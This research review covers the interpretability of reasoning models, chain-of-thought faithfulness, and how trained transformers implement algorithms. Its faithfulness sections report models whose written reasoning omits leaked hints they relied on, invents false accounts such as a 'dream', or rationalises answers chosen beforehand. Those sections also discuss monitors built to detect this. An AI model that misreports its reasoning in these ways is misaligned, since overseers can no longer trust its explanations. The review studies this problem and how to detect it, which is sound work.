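The model's strategy is the easiest part to read from the text but the hardest to confirm. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, warns that such readings often fail to connect the account in the text with the final result.

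### Heads that choose the next step of a proof

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, look for the model components that produce written proofs. Each prompt gives some facts, such as "A is true", and some rules for deriving new facts. Worked examples show the model a strict format in which every line names the premises, the rule and the new fact.

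Most tokens in such a proof are easy to predict. The tokens to which models gave a probability below 0.8 were mainly those that determine which premise is used, whether another is added, and which rule is applied. These few kinds of decision recur at every step of a long proof. For each kind, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ in one fact or rule, and patched attention heads from one prompt into the other.

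In all four open-weight models tested, the heads that read facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that made the decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the output of a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

In one set of pairs, the worked examples either explore all nearby facts first (breadth-first search) or follow one line of inference as far as it goes (depth-first search). Patching revealed heads that carry this search strategy from the examples to the choice of the next premise.

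Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the accuracy of individual proof steps to almost zero, while removing 3% at random did much less damage. On two established logic tests, one of the models, Phi-4, kept writing in the right format but scored 44.6% with two possible answers and 29.2% with three, which is no better than guessing. Removing all of these heads also hurt general knowledge more than random removal did, so they aren't specific to logic.

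These results show that models reuse a small set of heads for the same decisions throughout a proof. But each patch tests one decision after the earlier steps are already written, so it doesn't show how a wrong choice in step 2 would change step 5. The strict format also makes the decisions much easier to locate than in ordinary prose.

### Sentences that change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues measure the influence of a sentence by having the model write the rest of the chain again. They generate 100 continuations that start after the sentence and 100 that start just before it, where the model is free to write something else. From the second group they keep only the continuations whose replacement sentence has a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

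importance = Σₐ p_without(a) · ln( p_without(a) / p_with(a) )

Suppose 80% of continuations end in 19 and 20% end in 20 when the sentence is present, and 30% end in 19 and 70% end in 20 when it isn't. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. The importance would be 0 if the sentence made no difference to these percentages.

They applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten maths problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that reconsider an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that carry out calculations.

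An older method, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once, ranks the calculations as most important. Resampling ranks them lower because it measures the effect of the decision to calculate separately. Once the model has decided to convert 66666 to decimal, it will almost always carry out the conversion, so the decision gets the higher score. A low resampling score therefore doesn't mean that the calculation is unnecessary.

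Two other methods examine the model's attention. The first uses attention heads that Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. The second blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions in each later sentence change. Both agree only weakly with resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.20, respectively. The correlation for blocked attention rises to 0.34 for sentences close together, where direct effects are more likely to dominate.

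Resampling can miss a sentence that matters if the model would reach the same point without it. It also takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations. The researchers chose problems on which the model often fails, so the results may not carry over to problems that it nearly always solves, where few sentences could change the answer.

### Steering a model towards backtracking

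A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers add during generation to make a behaviour more likely, or subtract to make it less likely. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, each behaviour increased when its vector was added and decreased when it was subtracted. This shows that the behaviours depend on directions that researchers can find, but it doesn't explain why a model backtracks at one sentence and not another.

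*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares a reasoning model with its base model, which has had only pretraining. A backtracking vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model thus already has the direction but doesn't use it to backtrack, which could support either side in the dispute over what reasoning training adds.

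### The case that training teaches timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they build a hybrid in which the base model writes every token:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
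2. If they disagree, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 behaviours, such as checking a result.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that behaviour to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

Across four pairs of models trained by RL alone, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap on three maths benchmarks by steering about 5–12% of tokens. When the behaviour was picked at random, the hybrid closed only 20–28% of the gap in the two pairs tested, and steering in random directions made it less accurate than the base model. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap, which suggests imitation teaches behaviours the base model lacks.

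The hybrid did worse than this average on harder problems with larger models. For the two largest RL-trained pairs, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, it closed only about half of the gap on the two harder benchmarks. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors' success shows that a few directions can push the base model into useful behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the base model already had the skill.

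Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, use tokens instead of vectors. They generate responses to 120 problems from the AIME maths competition with the base model Qwen3-4B, but substitute the most probable token of its RL-trained version wherever it differs from the base model's. The two differ at about 4% of positions.

| Who writes the response | Right on one attempt (%) |
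|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Base model with the RL model's token at disagreements | 18.4 |
| RL model | 19.3 |

The borrowed tokens recover 90.5% of the gain, and the opening word alone recovers 35%. The second figure is lower than one might expect from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its RL-trained version. The RL model writes "Wait" almost six times per response, but inserting the word by rule lowers accuracy, so its benefit must depend on where it appears.

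However, 4% of a typical response is still about 250 tokens, and the RL model chooses each one with access to everything written so far. Those tokens are enough to convey a method the base model would not have found. The experiment shows that the gain depends on a small fraction of the token choices, but it leaves open whether those choices concern only timing.

Repeated sampling provides another argument. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when the base and RL models each get hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems, including nearly all of those the RL model solves. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model answered 29 school maths problems correctly only after RL, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base and RL models solved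 almost the same share of problems when given 256 attempts, 61.6% and 61.4%. But these scores count only final answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

### The case for new procedures

To show that RL has produced something new, researchers need to know what the model could do before RL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) therefore trains a model from scratch on an artificial grammar whose rules replace short strings with single letters, for example `ae` → `c` and `bc` → `a`. Pretraining contains only single-rule steps. In the RL stage, the model must reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it gets a reward only if the steps have the right format and lead to that letter.

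On harder problems, writing out every single-rule step would exceed the limit. RL led the model to combine steps, so it might rewrite `bae` as `a`, skipping the intermediate `bc`. These shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps about 12,500 iterations into training. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model solved such problems within 16 attempts.

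Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy successful attempts, worked less well because it also copies invalid shortcuts that happened to lead to the right letter. The RL method compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. RL makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among failures (75%) than among successes (50%), while fine-tuning on the successes would reinforce it.

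Shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data contained reductions in sequence. The same number of reductions scattered through the data was not enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After initial training on single steps, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at four levels of difficulty, out of 40 per level and with 16 attempts per circuit. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, a shortcut that training had never required.

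This is the strongest evidence for new procedures, because the researchers could check every step. But the problems are hard because of the token limit. With a larger limit, the pretrained model might solve them one rule at a time, so RL may have taught it to write shorter solutions rather than to solve a new kind of problem. The 1,024 failures also don't show that the shortcuts were absent before RL. If a solution needs four shortcuts and the model gives each a probability of 1%, it will write the whole solution once in 100 million attempts on average. Researchers could settle this by computing the probability that the starting model gives to each shortcut in the RL model's solutions. Probabilities of around 1% would mean that RL amplified steps the model already took occasionally. If the probabilities were near zero and rose only after the model had mastered the single steps, it would be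 fair to say that RL had produced a new procedure.

The two sides are also partly studying different things. Venhoff and colleagues study general behaviours such as checking a result, which are common in pretraining text, while Abdulsalam and colleagues study steps specific to one task. RL could well reuse the general behaviours and build the task-specific steps.

### Written results and stored activations

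When a model generates a token, it can use intermediate results that it wrote down earlier or ones that exist only in the stored keys and values of earlier positions (the KV cache). Researchers do not yet know how reasoning models divide their intermediate results between the two.

The intermediate results a model writes affect what it computes next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) changed intermediate values in the text, and the final answer often changed to match. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) found that in multi-step arithmetic, the model takes a value from the step that just stated it rather than recomputing it from the question.

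Activations can also hold results that appear nowhere in the text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put 100 dots after questions that ask a model to recall a number and add another to it. The researchers then replaced the keys and values at the dots with those from a question with a different answer. The dots are the same in both cases, so any effect must come from the activations. Among the model's candidates, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, although the model usually didn't fully switch to it.

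Finding a result in the cache doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) studied instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". A reader trained to recover the boxes' contents could do so from the cache at those words, but the original model mainly used the cache there to determine where to look.

An experiment can also easily miss an effect by changing too little. Reasoning models often restate the values they still need (*Random Attention*, 2026), so changing one copy may leave another intact. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that patching one filler token in Qwen3-235B had no meaningful effect, while patching all 100 did.

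The most direct measurement would extend the dot experiment to ordinary reasoning by changing the activations while keeping the text fixed. For both (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and (4 + 17) × 3 + 7, the chain can begin with "4 + 17 = 21". While writing this, the model may already have computed the next result, 42 or 63. Researchers would run both sums with this opening, then replace the opening's keys and values in the first run with those from the second. If the next written number shifted from 42 towards 63, the model would be using a result it had not yet written. As a comparison, they would change 21 to 22 in the text and measure the shift towards 44.

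Both shifts can use the same scale as circuit faithfulness, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. They needn't add up to 1, because the model may store a result in both places or recompute it from the question. As a control, a transplant from a question with the same numbers but different wording should change nothing. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) already uses part of this design by replaying a fixed chain with different compressed versions of the cache, but compression removes information without inserting a specific alternative.

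Researchers could repeat the measurement on base models and their RL-trained versions, with longer gaps between computing a result and using it. This would show whether reasoning training makes models write more of their intermediate results in the text or fewer. Only the developer could run this test on models whose weights are secret.

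## Whether the chain of thought reports the computation that produced the answer

Changing a number in the middle of a chain of thought (CoT) often changes the answer, so the text plays a part in the computation. But it can influence the answer without being a true account of how the model reached it. CoT faithfulness is the degree to which the written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. They divide this into four requirements:

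- Causal relevance: altering a written step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- Completeness: the chain mentions every critical factor.
- Soundness: the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic.

They call these requirements jointly necessary, but also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement is correct, because a chain of thought can accurately report bad reasoning.

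### Four chains for one problem

Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and also leaks the answer, 30 cm. The table shows four things a model might do.

| What the model does | What it writes | Correct? | Legible? | Does the text influence the answer? | Faithful? | Can a reader tell whether it used the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the leak, finds the third side, adds wrongly | The same steps, ending in 20 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
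| Copies the leaked 30 | A textbook derivation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copies the leaked 30 | That the answer came to it in a dream | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ignores the leak, calculates in private symbols | The private symbols | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody can tell | No |

The last column illustrates monitorability, a reader's ability to detect a given property from the text. The third row resembles an example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The model invented the dream, but a reader can see at once that it didn't solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model appears faithful but is hard to monitor because its chain omits key factors.

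Measurements also show these differences. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer is correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep generating text long after the answer is settled, so the later text is readable but has little influence on the answer.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

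In a 2023 study that helped shape later tests, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts with example questions whose options were reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought contained no mention of the pattern.

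Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. This measures whether the chain influences the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. A model that can answer an easy question without its chain will be scored as unfaithful even if the chain accurately describes its computation. The title of a later re-test, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, refers to the same problem.

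In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint that gave an answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the chain counted as faithful only if it mentioned the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a similar test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends a lot on the details of the test.

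METR copied three of Anthropic's hints, including one that says a Stanford professor favours option A. Every model it tested could get the answer from the hint with at least 99% confidence before writing anything. The models therefore had nothing to work out in the chain of thought, which may be one reason they so often did not mention the hint.

### Omission or false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test mistakes incomplete chains for unfaithful ones. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small open-weight models, where at least 80% of the relevant chains didn't mention the hint. Replacing each of these chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had affected the answers even though it left out the hint.

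They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer after prompt x and chain c. Let x′ be the prompt with the hint added, and c′ the chain the model writes in response to it. Then

direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the chain written without it raises the probability to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If removing the hint but keeping the chain written with it gives 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, although the chains didn't mention the hint.

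This shows that the chains helped cause the answers, but not that they were faithful. An argument for option B in the chain makes the model more likely to answer B, even if the model generated it only because of the hint.

Their other main argument is weaker. They had the model write many chains and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90% with 16 chains, which they take as a sign that single chains were merely incomplete. But the chance rises with more chains at any fixed rate of mention above zero. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. A reader also normally has only one chain. The comparison between hints is more informative, because for these small models extra chains hardly raised the chance of a mention when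 the hint was in metadata or in a visual mark next to the option.

All of these rates also depend on the language model used to classify whether a chain mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report that their classifier detected only 31% of the real mentions, and that only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. Their conclusions held when they limited the analysis to chains that contained none of the hint's words.

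### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

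- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no.
- The question it did worse on was one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time with the explanation that the comparison makes no sense for places so far apart.

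| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04 |

The reasoning models did much better, though the lowest figure is low partly because Claude often declined to give a clear answer. With the smaller budget, it did so at least once on 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget.

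Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what causes the contradictions. Rewording a question might lead the model to recall different facts, and the chain could accurately describe how those facts led to the answer. However, they found signs of the lean towards yes or no in the model's activations before it started to reason. They chose obscure subjects with similar values, where a model is likely to be uncertain, so the rates may be lower on questions it can answer reliably.

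In their second experiment, which used university competition problems, a model sometimes reached the right answer through a step that it judged illogical when asked about it in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. This claim misdescribes the written work, but a reader can detect the error because the text contains no such examination.

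### Predicting rationalisation from activations

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether they could predict from a model's activations that a hint would change its answer. They asked three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question without a hint and with a hint for each option. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They trained probes, classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the kind of response. For two of the three hint types, they left out chains of thought that contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

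Before the model had written anything, the probes could detect motivated responses with an AUC between 65% and 82%, where guessing gives 50%. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random other case. These early probes distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain. Probes applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano.

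The result fits the idea that a model sometimes picks an answer first and then writes a justification. A simpler explanation may be that the probes partly detect uncertainty about the question, since a model switches more easily when it is unsure. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only instructions.

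A separate probe was used to predict which option the hint favoured. In one example with Qwen-3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, close to chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint therefore became prominent again as the model approached its answer, though the model could have attended to it in the prompt throughout.

### The case against the chain as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without checking it by other means. Their argument has four premises:

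1. An explanation of a model's answer must be faithful.
2. Chains of thought are frequently unfaithful.
3. The mismatch comes from the transformer architecture, so better models will probably still have it.
4. Many people rely on chains as explanations anyway.

Whether an explanation must be faithful depends on its purpose. A doctor who wants to know why a diagnostic model chose one disease needs the real reason, because otherwise the doctor may miss a systematic error. Someone who monitors a model for sabotage needs only enough information to notice it. Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue this kind of monitoring. They answer the objection that humans rationalise too by arguing that people can check a person's account against other evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations directly.

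The evidence that chains of thought are frequently unfaithful is strong for simple hints and much weaker elsewhere. One cited example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, is an explanation the model gave after answering, not a chain of thought. In another, the chain gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. This chain omits a step, but a reader can see the inconsistency.

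Barez and colleagues support their architectural premise by arguing that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while text can describe only one line of reasoning. A transformer may also reach the same answer by several routes. For example, they report that deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" left a model's answer for the square root of 144 unchanged. These properties explain why a chain of thought leaves out parts of the computation, but not why it would include false claims. A model can also recall this square root in one forward pass, and Barez and colleagues say that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

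A later version of *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain reflecting the model's computation. The earlier version reported a similar overall share, 24.4%, but the results for autonomous systems differed more, at 17 of 27 papers (63%) in the earlier version and 14 of 37 (38%) in the later one. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the figures for single fields.

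The premises support the conclusion, which is only that a chain of thought isn't sufficient evidence by itself. This follows if some chains are misleading, even if most are accurate.

### The reply from tasks that need the text

METR argues that when a computation is too long for one forward pass, the chain of thought must carry real information, even if it leaves other things out. It tested this by giving models clues to the answers of maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, so a model that got the right answer had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, while others required the model to do arithmetic or solve a riddle.

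Under a relaxed standard, METR counted a chain as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in decoding it. In 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't decode the clue without writing out its reasoning, only three chains plausibly did neither. But the models mentioned the clue less consistently than they showed the decoding steps, and under a stricter standard that requires the mention, they weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

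A separate language model, which did not see the clue, then judged from the chain whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues, and about 99% even when the clues were simple. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that used no clue. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for each real case. These results are for 2025 models, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

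The two sides mostly draw on different tasks.

| Evidence | Task | Must the model write to use the hidden factor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Questions with the answer in a hint | No | Chains mention the hint about 25% or 39% of the time |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Multiple choice with a hint | No | Probes partly predict a switch before any text |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Comparing obscure facts | Probably not | 0.04% to 13.5% of pairs unfaithful |
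| Arcuschin and colleagues | Competition maths | No planted factor | Some right answers rest on illogical steps |
| METR | Hard maths with a coded clue | Yes | Three of 21,272 chains plausibly hide both the clue and its decoding |

These results are compatible. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but it usually has to write down the steps of a long calculation. The reply therefore works better for what a model calculated than for why it used that calculation. Relying on a clue may take very little computation, even if decoding it takes a lot. METR also needed a special prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them more likely to mention doing so.

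### No independent record of the computation

Every measurement above uses a substitute for faithfulness, such as mention of a hint or sensitivity to edits. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), no definitive metric of faithfulness exists without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning, and people probably cannot judge from a chain whether it matches what happened inside the model.

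Methods that examine activations still have this problem because of their labels. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the words that the Jacobian lens reads from a model's activations. The classifier's accuracy, with faithful and unfaithful chains weighted equally, averages about 75% over five datasets for one model and 74% for another. Small language models that read only the text average 58% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%.

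On one dataset, the labels record whether the chain discloses a hint. On the other four, they come from experts, who can agree on how a chain reads without knowing what the model computed. Another problem is that the activations come from two models reading finished chains, most of which other models had written. The classifier can detect patterns in the text that correlate with the labels, but it can't establish what the model that wrote the chain computed.

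A method that provided ground truth would have to do five things:

- Examine the model that wrote the chain, using its activations from that run.
- Identify the important factors and intermediate results without using the chain as a guide, since otherwise it would tend to find whatever the chain mentions.
- Predict how the answer changes when researchers alter those factors but keep the text fixed.
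- Measure how much each factor contributed, with a threshold chosen in advance for when leaving one out counts as unfaithful.
- Work on long chains as well as on multiple-choice questions.

A blind trial could test whether a method meets the second requirement. One team would plant possible influences, such as a hint or a biased order of examples, and rerun the model many times without each one to find out whether it changed the answers. The model would use the influence in some runs and ignore it in others. A second team would get the activations but not the chains, and would use the method to identify which influences the model had used. If the team did equally well whether or not the chain disclosed the influence, the method would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the text. If the team did well only when the chain disclosed the influence, the method would mostly be recovering the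 text from the activations. Researchers would still have to show that a method that passed can find influences that nobody planted.

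## Recovering and checking the algorithm a trained transformer runs

To judge whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need an independent account of what the model computed. For a few simple tasks, theory can help supply one by narrowing down which algorithms fit into a given number of layers. Each of these algorithms would produce certain intermediate results at certain layers, so interpretability researchers can look for those results in a trained model to find out which algorithm it learned.

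### Four ways to track the cups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for models that track three or five objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers, and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The model had to give the arrangement after every move, without a chain of thought. They considered four algorithms:

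| Algorithm | What the model has at move t after layer l | Arrangements complete after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The full arrangement if t is at most l + 1, otherwise only move t | l + 1 |
| Parallel | The full arrangement, after a fixed number of layers | All, from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | The combined effect of the last 2^l moves | 2^l |
| Parity-associative | Whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, then the rest as in the associative algorithm | 2^l, with parity known much earlier |

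The associative algorithm combines moves in pairs, so it needs only logarithmic depth. If each layer combines two blocks of moves, the algorithm completes 64 of the 100 arrangements by layer 6 and all of them by layer 7. With 12 layers, the sequential algorithm would get only 13 moves into the sequence. The parallel algorithm works for three objects but not for five, unless TC0 equals NC1.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training probes to read the arrangement and its parity from the vectors at each layer. They also used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differ only in the first move. In the run with the altered move, they restored the original vectors at positions 1 to t in one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model uses the associative algorithm, the effect of the first move has spread to a block of 2^l moves by layer l, so the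 number of positions they have to restore doubles with every layer. If it uses the sequential algorithm, that number grows by one per layer.

### What training chose

Every model that Li and colleagues examined in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and probing and patching always identified the same one. Only the parity-associative models have early attention heads that focus on the moves that change the parity, as one would expect if these models count those moves.

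Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Model size had little effect. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if trained from scratch. Training on parity alone before the main task led even pretrained Pythia models to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

Surprisingly, some of these models learned parity first, over all 100 moves, although small transformers usually fail to learn PARITY. The training data gave the right arrangement after every move, which may have helped by letting a model begin with the parity of short prefixes, but the study didn't test this.

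Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 33 layers for 100 moves, so the theory was right about the pairwise method but overestimated how many layers it needs. The trained models were also less general than the algorithm. With twelve layers, doubling could in principle handle 4,096 moves, but the models' accuracy dropped steeply not far beyond the training length.

Li and colleagues warn that these signs are necessary but not sufficient, because a model could show them and still use input features that the four algorithms leave out. It is also unknown whether language models track ordinary situations this way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates tasks whose updates overwrite a value, such as "Ana goes to the kitchen", from harder ones such as tracking five cups. A model may well use a different mechanism for the easier kind.

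### From a transformer to an automaton

Li and colleagues had to guess the candidate algorithms in advance. Translating the model's weights exactly would avoid this. Some idealised transformers recognise exactly the languages of certain finite automata, so one could in theory convert a transformer into an automaton and use standard tools to compare it with another or check whether it accepts any input. Barcelo and colleagues point out that the known conversions produce automata whose size grows super-exponentially with precision and the number of layers, and they question whether the conversions are practical.

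In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that much of this growth is unavoidable for hard attention. They construct a transformer that accepts only a complete record of a 2^n-bit binary counter as it counts from all zeros to all ones. The record labels every bit of the counter with an n-bit address. To check a bit, an attention head finds the most recent earlier bit with the same address, which is that bit's value one step before. The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. The shortest string an automaton accepts is no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs at least about 2^(2^n) states, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

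A transformer can be translated more compactly into linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe the order of symbols in a string. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the formula never has to be more than exponentially larger than the transformer, and that some transformers require a formula that large.

That example is contrived, but automata also get large for more natural tasks. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows that the number of states can grow as the number of grammar symbols raised to the power of the nesting depth. With 10 symbols and a depth of 8, this is on the order of 100 million states. Even a manageable automaton might describe the wrong model, because it is unclear how well hard attention approximates softmax attention, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025)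 notes.

### Models with known or readable algorithms

A researcher can also start with the program. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns programs written in RASP, the language C-RASP is based on, into transformer weights. Because the correct explanation is known, researchers can test whether an interpretability method finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

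Unlike most trained transformers, compiled transformers use hard attention, contain only the components the program needs, and keep different variables in separate directions of the residual stream. A method that works on them may fail on a trained model, so some researchers convert them into models whose weights look more like those learned by gradient descent.

Another approach is to train transformers with discrete internal values and discrete attention, so that researchers can read the trained model as a program. The program explains only that model, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may work differently.

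Barcelo and colleagues also discuss compressing an ordinary model before interpreting it, by rounding its weights or removing neurons or heads. They suggest requiring the compressed model to accept the same strings as the original. If the original gives every accepted string a probability above 0.6 and every rejected string one below 0.4, any compression that changes these probabilities by less than 0.1 meets the requirement. Removing whole layers seems harder. The proposal has no reported results so far.

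### Programs recovered from ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues made the most direct progress in 2026 with *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translate a trained GPT-2-style transformer into a program whose variables refer to tokens or positions rather than directions in the residual stream. The translation is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but it creates a separate variable for each path through the layers, so the program is enormous. They then delete every part that has little effect on the output and, where they can, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the previous position".

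For two models that find the most frequent symbol in a string, the initial program had 56 lines for the one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for the four-layer model. Both shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which counts how often each symbol appears and outputs the most frequent one.

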